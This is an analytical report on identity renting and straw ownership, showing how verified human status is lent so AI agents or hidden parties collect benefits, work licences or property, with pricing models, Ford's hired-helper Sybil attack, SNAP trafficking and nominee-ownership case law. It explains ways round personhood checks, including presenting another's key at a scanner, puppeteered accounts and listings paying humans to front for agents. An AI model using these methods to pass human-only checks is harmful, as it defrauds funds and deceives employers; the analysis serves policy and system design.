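# Identity renting and straw ownership: can benefits and property reserved for humans be kept from AI agents?

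## What is reserved for humans, and how a lent identity gets round it

A human-only entitlement is a payment, account, licence or property right that the rules reserve for verified humans. In identity renting, someone who does not qualify gets round the rules by paying a cooperating person who does for continuing use of that person's verified status. Such deals are much older than AI, but they have drawn new interest because AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks, including payments and hiring, with little human direction) are entering the economy, and because some plans for sharing AI-created wealth depend on telling people and machines apart.

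Suppose a fund pays $100 a month to any verified human. Daniel registers with his passport and an eye scan, and the fund opens an account after finding no earlier registration for him. He then gives the password to a company that runs an AI agent, and the company pays him $30 a month. The agent collects the $100 and spends or invests it on instructions Daniel never sees. When the fund requires a new selfie, the agent messages him and he takes one. Daniel is the holder, the human whose identity qualifies. The company is the renter, the party that controls or profits from what he qualifies for. If nobody at the company is really directing the agent, the agent is the renter instead.

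The fund and Daniel are invented, but each part of the example has a real counterpart. According to Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI*, a year-long programme of small token grants is open to anyone who verifies with World, an iris-scanning identity project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded under the name Worldcoin. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for errands in the physical world, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. Most of those people presumably signed up to run errands rather than to rent out their identities. But *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of such a marketplace, reproduces a listing that offered $15 for opening a new email account and registering it on a voice or verification service. The listing had 15 places, and 87 people applied. A human may well have posted it, since it came through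 the ordinary website, but the applications show that people were willing to do the job.

### Four questions about the person

Whether Daniel has cheated depends on what the fund's designers wanted to establish about him. They might have wanted any of four things:

- **Reality:** is there a real person behind the claim?
- **Uniqueness:** is this person different from everyone who has already registered?
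- **Control:** does this person decide what the account does?
- **Benefit:** does this person get what the account brings in?

Daniel passes the tests for being a real person and being unique without lying. He fails the test for control and only partly meets the one for benefit, since he gets $30 of the $100.

Most of the engineering has gone into reality and uniqueness, because if a fund pays per account and accounts are free, someone will write a script to open thousands of them. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party gains extra shares or votes by controlling many identities that should belong to separate people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), a design for websites that admit only clients a person vouches for, cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that Sybil attacks are always possible in a system with no central authority to certify identities.

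Proof of personhood covers methods of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system. *Proof of Personhood Explained* (2026), by Human Passport, a provider of such checks, reduces the idea to "Are you human?" and "Have you already registered?" In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026), Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues also want evidence that the person is "reputable", and optionally proof of age or affiliation, all of which Daniel could supply too.

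Vitalik Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, defines a proof-of-personhood system as one that keeps a list of cryptographic keys and guarantees that a unique human controls each key. But the Worldcoin sign-up he describes does not check who controls the key. An app on the user's phone makes a pair of keys, a private one for acting and a public one by which others recognise the account. The user looks into a scanner's camera while holding up a code that contains the public key. The scanner checks that the user is a real human and that the iris matches no earlier user's, then signs the registration. A person can therefore hold up a code from somebody else's app in return for money, and it seemed to Buterin in 2023 that people were already doing so. The company itself promised less than Buterin's definition requires. According to *Some rough impressions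 of Worldcoin*, a cryptographer's blog post, it insisted that the iris scan has exactly one purpose, to catch people who sign up twice.

A stricter operator can ask the registered person to verify again. A liveness check, often a selfie or a scan, tests that the person is present at that moment, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires expiry or regular re-authentication for the digital credentials it proposes. These checks test control only slightly, because they show that Daniel is alive and reachable, and the company pays him to be reachable.

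Even the evidence that a user is real and unique varies in quality with what a service requires. World offers checks by selfie, government document or iris scan, and each company that uses it chooses which to require, Axios reported in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Adler and colleagues warned two years earlier that AI tools could fake a selfie of a person with a matching driving licence.

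None of these methods traces where the money comes from. A personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real, unique person without revealing who, would make tracing it harder by design, because a service that has promised not to learn who Daniel is will struggle to find out who pays him.

### Forged, stolen, sold and rented identities

Misuse of identity can usefully be sorted by whether the original owner agreed to it. *A categorisation of rearrangement of identity linkage*, from the European identity research network FIDIS, does roughly this. A takeover happens without the owner's consent, while a delegation, which FIDIS also calls licensing, happens with it. Two people may also exchange identities, as some shoppers do with loyalty cards, or a person may create an identity that belongs to nobody.

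Much delegation is harmless, as when a wife lends her husband a bank card or an employee lets a colleague answer the mail during a holiday. Delegation becomes fraud when somebody else is relying on the identity. In one FIDIS example, David Beckham authorises a look-alike to open a supermarket and they split the fee. Beckham loses nothing, but the supermarket has paid for him and got someone else.

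Consent alone does not separate Daniel's deal from an outright sale, though. For that one also has to look at who has control afterwards.

| Kind | Does the real person consent? | Who has control afterwards? | What is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | No such person exists | The forger | The person |
| Stolen identity | No | The thief, until the victim notices | The match between the user and the document |
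| Sold identity | Yes, once | The buyer; the seller leaves | The idea that the person who registered still uses the account |
| Rented identity | Yes, for as long as the deal lasts | The renter, with the holder on call | Nothing in the documents or scans |
| Straw ownership | Yes | The hidden party, who instructs the named owner | Any statement about whom the asset is for |

Straw ownership has an older vocabulary. A straw purchase is a purchase by an eligible person on behalf of someone who is ineligible or wants to stay hidden. A nominee is a person named as director, shareholder or owner who acts on another's instructions. The beneficial owner is the person who actually controls or profits from an asset, regardless of whose name is on the paper. If Daniel's fund handed out shares instead of cash, and he held them on the company's orders, he would be a nominee, and whoever controls or profits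 from the company would be the beneficial owner. Identity renting and straw ownership overlap, but a rented identity is used to open an account that someone else operates, while a straw owner is named as the owner of an asset on someone else's behalf.

### Why renting is the hard case

Forgery and theft leave something false for an inspector to find, such as a document that no office issued or a face that does not match. But Daniel's passport is genuine, the iris is his, and he took the selfie himself this morning, so even a perfect scanner would only confirm that he is Daniel.

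Selling an identity is easier to disrupt than renting one out, because a buyer can't pass the next check that requires the original person's face, while a renter can have that person return for it. Idena, a blockchain that tested every few weeks whether its users were human, undermined the sale of accounts. But Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found operators paying people to keep verifying while the operators controlled the accounts, an arrangement known as puppeteering.

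Porcelli treats people who sell the use of their own proofs as one of seven adversaries, but concedes that they satisfy the letter of the rules, since a person does vouch for the buyer's software. The system "cannot tell a rented token from a delegated one", and it has to accept delegated ones because one of the design's stated goals is to let people have a program act for them. World also allows delegation. Snow (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that the company's toolkit lets verified humans delegate their identity to AI agents. So a woman whose own assistant collects her $100 and a man who has rented out his account can look the same to the fund. The difference lies in a private agreement about who gives the orders and who keeps the money, which neither party has any reason to show the fund.

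Uniqueness checks still limit how much each holder can rent out. In the strictest version of Porcelli's design, a person can appear on a site only once in a given period, so anyone who rents out that appearance gives up their own. A company that wants a thousand of the fund's payments must find, pay and manage a thousand people like Daniel. Adler and colleagues make a similar point about dating sites, where someone can give an AI a verified profile to run a scam, but one profile does far less damage than many running in parallel. Uniqueness checks therefore hinder anyone who wants to operate at scale, but not a renter who needs only one account.

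### Cash, work accounts and property

How much a rented identity is worth, and who gets hurt, depends on what it unlocks.

Cash is the simplest. A hundred dollars is worth the same to the company as to Daniel, and the company needs no skill to collect it. The loss is easy to measure (here $70 a month), and the fund can end it by stopping the payments once it discovers the arrangement. Basic incomes belong in this category. So do airdrops (free distributions of crypto tokens to accounts that meet set conditions), at least when the recipient sells the tokens straight away.

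An account that permits work earns money only when somebody does the work, so its value depends on the renter's abilities. An agent that can work through the night may earn far more from a freelancer's account than the freelancer would. Customers and employers also have a stake, because they relied on a check of a particular person, and so do other workers, who now compete with whoever is really behind the account. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* includes a listing at $60 an hour for someone to adopt a supplied professional profile in every interview and then in daily messages with the team. The human fronts for a persona that somebody else has written, and the pay suggests how much a convincing front is worth.

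For lasting property or a licence, the renter may need the holder for only one afternoon, to sign for the land or the permit, and the asset can then produce income for decades. Stopping future payments does not undo the arrangement; somebody has to discover it and take the asset back. The renter also runs a risk, because the holder owns the asset on paper and might decide to keep it. In the related case of companies, *The Agent Economy* (2026) observes that AI agents, which have no legal status of their own, still depend on human directors or beneficiaries even when someone incorporates them through a shell company or a trust. Anyone who wants an agent to run a business therefore has a use for a compliant human on the register.

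### Who wants human-only entitlements, and for what

The most prominent proposal combined proof of personhood with a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Worldcoin launched in 2023 with a plan, as Fortune (2023) described it, to scan people's eyes and then send them recurring grants of cryptocurrency, because AI might put them out of work. According to an investor's press release carried by AAP (2026), more than 39 million people had joined the network by July 2026, and an iris scanner had verified more than 18 million of them.

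Smaller projects had the same idea earlier. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) reviewed proof-of-personhood systems and found that all but one paid, or aimed to pay, a form of basic income in their own currency. The income was partly a defence, and they wrote that it should ideally make honest membership worth more than a member could get by selling their identity. This defence is weaker against renting, because a larger payment also raises what a renter can afford to offer.

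World and Altman have since become less enthusiastic about the cash version. World's 2026 strategy leaves out basic income and concentrates on selling verification to businesses, as Biometric Update reported in *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. In remarks that Weeks quotes in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Altman says he believes in basic income less than he did and prefers "collective ownership" of computing power, shares or something similar. If such stakes were tradable or inheritable, people would be entitled to lasting property instead of cash, and a single deal with a holder could capture far more.

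These proposals have two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to support humans by making sure they have an income, a say, or a share in what machines produce. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) argues for personhood as a source of "inalienable digital participation rights" that survive loss, theft, coercion and fakery. A holder who willingly rents out such a right poses a different threat from those four. If the right is inalienable, Daniel should not be able to rent it out even if he wants to.

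The other aim is to keep AI agents out. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) raises the worry that superintelligent systems could together hold enough assets to move markets, affect political outcomes or withhold resources from human use. It also warns that the line between managing someone's property and owning property "can dissolve quickly in practice", which fairly describes what happens to Daniel's account. By contrast, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whose position *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) summarises, would grant AI systems economic rights like those of corporations. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* makes a related but milder demand, that there be a morally and legally accountable person somewhere in the chain. Daniel is that person on paper, though he knows nothing about the decisions he is accountable for.

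The same deal can do well on one of the two aims and badly on the other. Daniel's arrangement gives him $30 of the intended $100, and if competition among renters raised his fee to $95, it would look nearly successful as support for humans. At either fee, it fails completely as a barrier to AI agents. Conversely, a rule could shut out every agent and still leave Daniel no better off, if a human middleman collected $70 of his money instead.

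## When renting an identity pays, and who keeps the gain

Daniel rents out his account for $30 a month, but nothing so far explains why the company pays him $30 instead of $5 or $95. The fee has to cover what the deal costs Daniel and still leave the company a gain. The model below, created for this report with invented dollar figures, shows the lowest and highest fees that meet both conditions.

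### The floor and the ceiling

The floor is the lowest monthly rent a holder would accept. It is the sum of what they would get by claiming unaided, the cost of their time and the expected penalty. (An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a 1% chance each month of losing $2,000 counts as $20.) The ceiling is the most a renter would offer. It is what the entitlement is worth to the renter, minus running costs, minus the loss the renter expects from detection or from a holder who defects and keeps the money. A deal is possible only if

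value to renter − running costs − expected loss ≥ unaided claim + time + expected penalty.

Three cases with the same costs come out very differently.

| Dollars a month | Cash, informed holder | Cash, holder who would not otherwise claim | Work licence, informed holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the renter | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Running costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 30 | 30 | 30 |
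| **Ceiling** | **160** | **160** | **960** |
| Unaided claim | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected penalty | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Floor** | **223** | **23** | **223** |
| Gain to divide | none (63 short) | 137 | 737 |

Cash is harder to rent than it looks because a dollar is worth the same to both sides. The $200 cancels out, leaving only the $63 of costs. Doubling the payment to $400 raises the most the renter would pay to $360 and the least the other person would accept to $423, so the renter is still $63 short. A large basic income is therefore no easier to rent from informed people than a small one.

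But some people would never have claimed. They may not have heard of the payment, be able to get through the registration, or trust the office that runs it. They give up nothing by renting, so $23 is enough. People in between could also strike a deal if they expect less than $137 a month from claiming alone, after allowing for the hassle and the chance of a refusal.

A human would clear $200 a month with the work licence, and an agent that works around the clock would clear $1,000, so both parties can gain from a rental even when both are fully informed. A publicity campaign would therefore end many of the cash deals but none of the licence rentals.

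Designers of proof-of-personhood systems have tended to measure only the cost of getting an identity. Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, proposes grading a verification method by how many dollars it takes to forge an identity the method would accept, and argues that only a market can provide an objective figure. A related note, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, considers how much an attacker must pay for a second, third or nth approved key. Ideally, a person's first key would be free and every further one infinitely expensive. These prices are useful, but they need to be compared with the value of what the identity unlocks. A minimum price of $23 is enough to protect a $5 coupon but gives the work licence almost no protection. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), which analyses the cost of Sybil attacks, acknowledges that its guarantees hold only to the extent that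 nobody can resell or share the credential or have automated agents generate it.

### How the two sides divide the gain

A holder who would not otherwise claim could agree with a company on any rent from $23 to $160. If only one company recruits in a town where nobody knows what the account brings in, it can offer $25 and people may well be grateful. The rent should rise towards $160 if five companies recruit there and people compare offers.

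A holder who learns that the account brings in $200 may ask for more rent, but may also realise that they could claim the money themselves. The lowest rent they will accept then rises to $223, which is more than the account brings in, so the renter has to leave. A company that rents cash entitlements therefore has a reason to keep its holders ignorant even when it has no rivals, whereas a company that rents work licences can be frank with them.

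Urgent need can lead even an informed holder to rent out an identity. Someone who owes the landlord on Friday may prefer $100 today to $200 at the end of the month, and a renter who pays at once is in effect lending money at a very high interest rate. If the wait makes an unaided claim worth less than $137 to the holder, the deal goes through even when both sides are fully informed. Poverty may also make the penalty a weaker deterrent, since a fine means little to someone who could never pay it. Where people register online, a renter can recruit in the poorest places. Bryan Ford, the computer scientist who argues for inalienable participation rights, noted that a basic income large enough to matter in a rich country would let an attacker hire verifiers in much poorer regions for less than the payment is worth, though he added that this might even be desirable.

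How much the human gains depends on the rent. At $23, a person who would not otherwise have claimed the benefit is only compensated for their time and risk. At $160, they are $137 a month better off and receive four-fifths of what the programme intended, which is respectable support even though an agent controls the account. The licence holder does better still. An informed holder would rather do the work than accept less than $223, so on average the deal leaves them no worse off than the rules intended, although it fails to reserve licences for humans just as it fails to reserve benefits.

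Daniel's $30 fits the middle column. With a $100 payment and the same costs, the company can pay him at most $60 without losing money. Daniel needs at least $123 if he would have claimed alone and $23 if he wouldn't. At $30, he gains $7 and the company keeps $30. Competition could push his fee up to $95 only if the company's monthly costs fell from $40 to $5 or less.

### Ford's hired helpers

The table assumes that a renter needs one human for each entitlement. Ford has worked out what happens when that limit leaks.

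Ford's target is systems in which users check one another in small groups at set times, online in Idena and in person in Encointer. The software assigns identities to groups but cannot tell which person attends for which identity. An attacker can therefore invent identities and hire gig workers to attend for them, using a different worker each time if necessary. Ford would not count this as a successful Sybil attack if the attacker had to hire one worker for every identity in every cycle, because there would be as many humans as identities. But the attacker can manage with fewer workers in two ways. Real people miss meetings, so the rules may require only 50% attendance, which lets one worker keep two identities valid. And sometimes the attacker happens to control every identity in a group, so nobody needs to attend.

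Suppose 10,000 identities meet in pairs, the attacker holds 1,000 of them, and each collects $100 a cycle. (The percentages are Ford's; the dollar amounts are illustrative.) The attendance rule cuts the number of helpers he needs to 500. About one time in ten, his identity meets another of his own, which lowers the number to roughly 450. He can pay each helper a full basic income of $100, spending about $45,000 to collect $100,000.

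Each round in Ford's model has two phases. In the savings phase, the attacker accumulates the surplus. In the expansion phase, he uses it to pay extra helpers for long enough to get new identities verified. By the end of the round, he has twice as many identities, and their income covers their upkeep. The next round is easier because his identities meet each other more often. In Ford's simulation, with 10,000 honest users, meetings in pairs and a 50% attendance rule, the network lasted 44 verification cycles.

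Once the attacker holds a third of all identities, he needs at most one helper for every two honest users, because only meetings with honest users require a human and he can skip half of those. Against 10,000 honest users, he needs at most 5,000 helpers, however many identities he adds. His wage bill therefore stops growing, and he can keep adding identities to take whatever share of the basic income he likes.

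Stricter rules make the attack less profitable. Requiring full attendance removes the larger saving, and larger groups make it rare for a meeting to consist entirely of the attacker's identities. For someone with a tenth of the identities, this happens about one time in a thousand in groups of four. Ford thought that the two rules together would probably make the attack unattractive, given the trouble of hiring people. His model leaves out that trouble, the cost of entry, and the split between the organiser and the helpers. It also assumes that software cannot pass the checks by itself, and the attacker profits more to the extent that it can.

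These helpers need not be poor or badly informed. The attacker can pay each of them slightly more than a whole basic income and still take in over twice what he spends, so even the informed holder from the table would sign up. Every helper is well supported while one party captures the system. The profit comes entirely from having one person hold several identities, so a check that ties each identity to a different body, such as an iris scan, should remove it. The table's figures would then apply to a renter again.

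### What food stamps sell for

American food stamps offer a test of the pricing with real money. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households money on a card that they may spend only on food. *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wilson, 2021) describes the most common kind of trafficking, in which recipients sell their benefits to a food shop for cash at a discount. The shop charges the card for groceries it never hands over, and the government pays the shop. The household is selling a benefit rather than renting out its identity, but it and the shop still have to agree on a price, as the parties to an identity rental do.

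The model predicts that most households won't sell their benefits. *Craig Gundersen on Food Stamps*, a blog post about the views of the economist Craig Gundersen, explains that most recipients spend more on food than the benefit covers, so if they sold it, they would have to buy the same food with other money. A person who receives $120 and wants only $100 of food would gain from selling only the last $20.

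The official figures are consistent with this. Wilson estimated that between 2015 and 2017 recipients and shops trafficked 2.0% of benefits, or $1.3 billion a year. The estimate falls to 1.6%, or $1.0 billion a year, if a shop counts as trafficking only when the government barred it explicitly for that. (USDA's summary page, *The Extent of Trafficking in SNAP*, pairs the lower rate with about $1.27 billion, which doesn't match the full study.) In December 2025, Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* still gave 1.6% as the most recent estimate.

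These figures are also shaky. Investigators concentrate on suspicious shops, so the estimate reweights their findings to resemble shops in general. It then assumes that a small shop caught trafficking did so with 90% of the benefits it redeemed, and a large shop with 40%. GAO's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2018), an audit for the US Congress, traced that assumption to conversations with investigators in the 1990s and found that the agency had never checked it. GAO said the true figure behind an earlier $1 billion estimate could be anywhere from $960 million to $4.7 billion. The method would also miss most sales between neighbours, because it looks only at shops. Still, even $4.7 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $64 billion the programme paid out in 2017, so it seems safe to say that most recipients don't sell their benefits.

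Those who do sell their benefits get well below face value. GAO's example is $50 in cash for $100 in benefits. A Virginia shop owner admitted paying about half (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Virginia, *Lynchburg Store Owner Pleads Guilty to Federal Food Stamp Fraud*). Prosecutors in Washington State allege that another owner, who pleaded not guilty in 2026, paid the same rate, $100 for $200 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Tacoma grocery store owner indicted for food stamp fraud scheme*). *What Are Food Stamps Worth?* (Whitmore 2002) reports a broader and much older survey, which found stamps trading at about 65% of face value.

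Whitmore's work explains some of the selling. She estimated that 20 to 30% of recipients would spend less on food than their benefit if they got cash instead, and that these people valued their benefits at 80% of face value on average. Their last few dollars of food money are presumably worth less to them than the average dollar, so 65% may be a fair offer for the surplus. Selling a whole month's benefit for half its value is harder to explain. According to *Food Insecurity, SNAP Program Integrity, and the Need for Evidence-Based Oversight* (Plata-Nino, 2026), an anti-hunger group's testimony to Congress, the average SNAP household had a gross income of about $1,117 a month in 2024 and received about $341 in benefits. It would get about $170 by selling those benefits at half price. The most likely motive seems to be an overdue bill. Wilson's finding that trafficking was much more likely at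 shops in poorer neighbourhoods also suggests that sellers needed cash, though it concerns where the shops are and not who sold.

Part of the shop's half compensates it for risk. The shop could be permanently excluded from the programme, and the Tacoma owner faces up to twenty years in prison on each type of charge. Higher volume makes detection more likely. The Virginia shop's monthly SNAP sales rose from about $2,600 in 2018 to $65,000 in 2023, and its average sale was $115.77, compared with $40.61 at similar shops, which is easy to spot in transaction records. Competition among buyers is probably weak. Small shops handled about 15% of redemptions but over 95% of the trafficking, and none of them can advertise its rate. Nobody has measured how much of the shop's half is payment for risk and how much is gain, so we know from the half-price rate what sellers accept, but not how good a bargain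 the buyers get.

We can learn little from food stamps about the possibly large number of people who never claim, because someone without a card has nothing to sell. Plata-Nino says that applications often run to more than twenty pages, and that more than 4 million people have lost SNAP benefits since July 2025, some of whom may still be eligible but unable to get through the procedure. An AI agent that can fill in twenty pages for pennies could recruit such people as holders. It could also fill in the form for them and let them keep the money, and then they would have no reason to rent out their identities.

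### Making the right unsaleable

The law already bans selling SNAP benefits, and economists and lawyers have argued for decades about when such a ban is wise. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the standard framework in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it and pay a price set by a court or agency. Under a rule of inalienability, even a willing owner may not sell. A property rule for the work licence would allow the rental. A liability rule might let an agent work without any human's permission if its operator paid a fixed fee, perhaps into a fund for displaced workers.

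Calabresi and Melamed's main economic argument for a ban concerns third parties. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there may be too many of them to organise and buy the polluter out. This argument applies well to the work licence, because the $737 gain leaves out the effects on other workers and on customers who thought they were hiring a person. It applies less well to cash, since an informed holder wouldn't rent out their identity anyway. But Calabresi and Melamed also allowed for people who bind themselves in advance, like Ulysses at the mast. A person might sensibly vote for a basic income that nobody can rent out, knowing that they would be tempted to do so in a bad month.

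Susan Rose-Ackerman added in 1985 that the law can treat sales and gifts differently. A fund could let Daniel's sister or his own software collect the money as a favour but forbid him to charge for access. That would preserve harmless delegation, though the fund still could not detect a private payment. She also saw limits on transfer as a way to direct a benefit to the intended group when direct checks are expensive. If nobody can resell a benefit, it mostly attracts people who want to use it.

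However, a ban also hurts the person who wanted to sell. Whitmore estimated that giving people food stamps instead of cash wasted half a billion dollars a year, though she expected an underground market to recover some of it. She also found that recipients who got cash bought less soda and juice, with no harm to their nutrition. Margaret Jane Radin argued in 1987 that some things close to a person's identity should not be for sale, even if people may give them away. But she recognized a double bind, in which selling such things may degrade poor people and forbidding the sale takes away money they need. A ban that does nothing about their poverty does not solve this problem.

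The model gives a rough idea of what a ban would have to do. If renting were legal, with no penalty for the holder and no expected loss for the renter, the company could offer up to $190 for the cash entitlement. An informed holder would still want $203, so a ban makes no difference to that person. To stop the other two deals by punishing holders, the expected penalty would have to exceed $157 a month for the person who would not otherwise claim and $757 for the licence holder. If the chance of being caught is 1% a month, the fines would have to exceed $15,700 and $75,700. More selfie checks wouldn't solve the problem either, because at $3 of time each, it would take 46 extra checks a month to block the cash deal. Honest claimants would have to complete them too, and some would give up and become easy recruits. Helping the non-claimer to claim raises the lowest payment that person would accept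 from $23 to $223 without fining anybody, but it doesn't affect the licence deal.

A ban on selling the right also weakens the renter's position, because a court will usually refuse to make Daniel hand over the money he promised. The company should therefore expect to lose more than $30 a month unless it has another way to make him pay.

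## How a renter keeps the human to the bargain

On paper, Daniel owns everything in his deal with the company. The account with the fund is in his name, so he can reset the password with a selfie and keep the next $100. If the company complains, he can report it to the fund. A man who holds a flat for a hidden owner can do more damage, because he can sell the flat.

The company's expected loss of $30 a month already allows for this. That loss could rise to $67 and the company could still afford the $23 minimum for someone who would never have claimed alone. Anyone renting cash benefits can therefore tolerate a good deal of dishonesty, unlike someone who has put a building in another person's name.

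### Trust, threats and signed papers

The cheapest method is to keep paying the human. If the company pays Daniel only after each $100 arrives, he can cheat it of one payment before it drops him, and then he loses his $30 a month. Losing that income deters him only if he can't or won't collect the $100 alone.

Repeated dealing works badly for property, because rent alone can't stop a holder from taking an asset he values as highly as the market does. Suppose Daniel holds a $100,000 flat for the company, and values $1 a month for ever at $100 today. His $30 a month is then worth $3,000 to him, so he gains far more by taking the flat. The company would have to pay him $1,000 a month to match the flat's value, which is everything the flat earns if it earns 1% of its value each month.

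Hidden owners therefore tend to choose people who would lose more than the rent if they broke the deal, such as a cousin or a driver. A driver who sells his employer's flat also loses his job, and a cousin has to face the family. Trust and threat can be hard to tell apart in such relationships. Some renters threaten violence, and others threaten exposure. The company, for example, has the messages in which Daniel agreed to cheat the fund. But exposure usually hurts both sides, so the threat is credible mainly if the company has less to lose than Daniel does, for instance because it is anonymous and abroad.

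Documents signed in advance let a hidden owner act quickly in a dispute. If a nominee director has signed an undated letter of resignation, the owner can fill in the date and remove the director the same day. A power of attorney lets the owner run the bank account or sign a sale in the holder's name. But the holder can usually revoke a power of attorney and tell the bank, and a resignation changes who runs a company without changing who owns its shares or its land. Both documents also work only as long as banks, registrars and judges accept them.

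For an online account, the renter can keep the password and the phone that receives the security codes. This helps with day-to-day control, but a buyer can't be sure the seller kept no copy of the password. Idena exploited that doubt by locking part of each account's earnings as a stake, which a seller who had kept a copy could take when leaving the deal.

When two strangers distrust each other, the usual remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both have done their part. But if the deal is illegal, the third party could steal the money, and investigators could make them identify the other two. The third party also needs some way to know whether Daniel did what he promised.

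### When the courts refuse to help

An ordinary landlord in a dispute would sue. Much depends on whether a hidden owner can sue too, and the law on this varies widely between countries.

The Philippines reserves private land for its citizens and for companies that are at least 60% Filipino-owned, with an exception for inheritance. Foreigners who want a house there sometimes pay for one in the name of a Filipino partner. Helmut Muller, a German, paid 528,000 pesos for a plot in Antipolo and 2.3 million for the house on it, with the title in his wife's name. After they separated, he asked only for his money back. The Supreme Court refused in 2006, because he had known about the ban when he bought. In *Matthews v Taylor* (2009), the same court held that a British husband could not challenge a 25-year lease his wife had granted on a beach plot, even though he said he had paid for the plot.

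The holder therefore ends up with the land without having to prove that the foreigner broke a promise. One way round this is for a hidden owner who can't enforce a claim to sell it, presumably at a discount, to somebody who may be able to. In *Borromeo v Descallar* (2009), an Austrian had paid for a house and land in his partner's name and later sold his claim to a Filipino. The court sided with the Filipino buyer, reasoning that the land was now in the hands of someone who could lawfully own it.

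India used to take a similar approach. A 1988 law banned *benami* property, which one person pays for and another holds in name, and barred the real owner from suing the named one. It also allowed the government to confiscate the property, but successive governments never set up a procedure for doing so. In 2012, according to Business Standard, the government said it kept no record of properties attached under the law. In practice, a named owner who refused to give the property back could keep it.

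India's amended law took effect in November 2016. According to a summary of a release by the country's tax board, the CBDT, the state can freeze and confiscate the property and prosecute the real owner, the name-lender and anyone who helped them. The board set up 24 units to enforce the law. The real owner still can't sue for the property, and the name-lender isn't allowed to give it back. If officials discover the deal and prove it, the state takes the property.

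Freezing property has been much easier than confiscating it. Taxscan, a tax news site, reported that by January 2018 officials had frozen property worth over 35 billion rupees in more than 900 cases, but the authority that reviews these orders had confirmed only five of them. One of the five concerned a property company that had bought about 50 acres in other people's names. The Ministry of Finance told parliament that by the end of that year officials had identified more than 2,000 benami transactions and frozen property worth over 69 billion rupees (then about $1 billion) in more than 1,800 cases. The average case involved roughly half a million dollars, so the same units are unlikely to pursue cases worth $100 a month.

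The process can start quickly. In a case that reached the Delhi High Court (2025), officials issued the notice and froze the property on the same day in March. The adjudicating authority issued its own notice five months later. Finishing takes much longer. In November 2026, an appeal tribunal upheld a freeze on 53 million rupees that dated from 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Tribunal upholds ₹5.3 crore attachment linked to Satyendar Jain* (2026). Business Standard found that notices fell from 430 in the 2019–20 financial year to 154 in 2021–22, and that no figures on convictions were available. The pandemic may explain part of the fall. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the amended law did not apply to earlier deals, but it withdrew that judgment in 2024 for a fresh hearing.

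English courts are more favourable to the person who paid. If one person buys a house in another's name, the courts generally presume that the buyer did not mean it as a gift, and treat the named owner as holding it in trust for the buyer. In *Tinsley v Milligan* (1993), two women bought a house together but registered it in Tinsley's name alone, so that Milligan could claim welfare benefits as if she were a lodger. When they fell out, Milligan claimed her half. The House of Lords gave it to her, by three votes to two, because she could prove her payment without having to mention the fraud.

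The Supreme Court replaced that test in *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Patel had given Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's shares using inside information. The information never came, so Mirza made no bets, but he kept the money. The court ordered him to repay it. Judges should now ask what the broken rule is for, whether other public policies matter, and whether refusing the claim would be a proportionate response to the wrongdoing. The leading judgment added that denying Milligan her share would have been disproportionate.

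English law is therefore a weak deterrent to straw ownership, since a hidden owner who paid for an asset has a fair chance of getting it back. But in Daniel's case the fund supplied the $100, and the company has only his promise to pass it on. *Patel* is about undoing a bargain, so a court that returned an advance on the rent might well refuse to order Daniel to hand over next month's payment, because that would help the company defeat the fund's rule.

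| Law | Can the hidden owner recover the asset in court? | Who usually ends up with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines (land) | No, but an eligible buyer of the claim may succeed | The holder |
| India, 1988–2016 | No | The holder |
| India, since November 2016 | No | The state if it proves the deal; otherwise whoever controls the asset |
| England | Often | The person who paid |

The harshest of these laws are not necessarily the best at breaking up deals. A Filipino holder who breaks the deal can keep a house, but an Indian holder who reports one loses the flat and may go to prison, so after 2016 both sides had a strong reason to keep quiet. India's parliament seems to have noticed the problem, because in 2024 it allowed officials to offer name-lenders immunity in return for a full account. Even with immunity, though, the holder loses the flat, and may do better to keep it and stay quiet.

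The weakness of the Philippine rule is that it matters only once the relationship has broken down. Muller's marriage served in place of a contract until it ended. A law that lets the holder keep everything will deter a renter much more when the holder is a stranger than when the holder is a spouse, so it should work better against a company that recruits people like Daniel online than against the couples it mostly catches.

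### Cancelling a sold identity

Vitalik Buterin suggested in 2023 that an identity system could give holders a similar power without going to court, by letting people cancel an identity and register again. Suppose Daniel sells his credential outright for $500. A week later he returns to the scanner, which recognises his iris, cancels the old key and accepts a new one, so the buyer has paid $500 for one week's use. The system doesn't have to find the buyer or prove that a sale took place. Any buyer who knows Daniel can cancel the key should refuse to pay $500, even if Daniel intends to keep his word.

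For this to work, Daniel must be able to re-register using only his body, because he no longer has the old key. But Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that someone who obtained a person's iris data and could fool the scanner might try to take over the credential by renewing it. They also note that the money in a World wallet depends on a private key unrelated to the iris. Re-registering would therefore restore Daniel's future payments, but not any tokens already in the old wallet.

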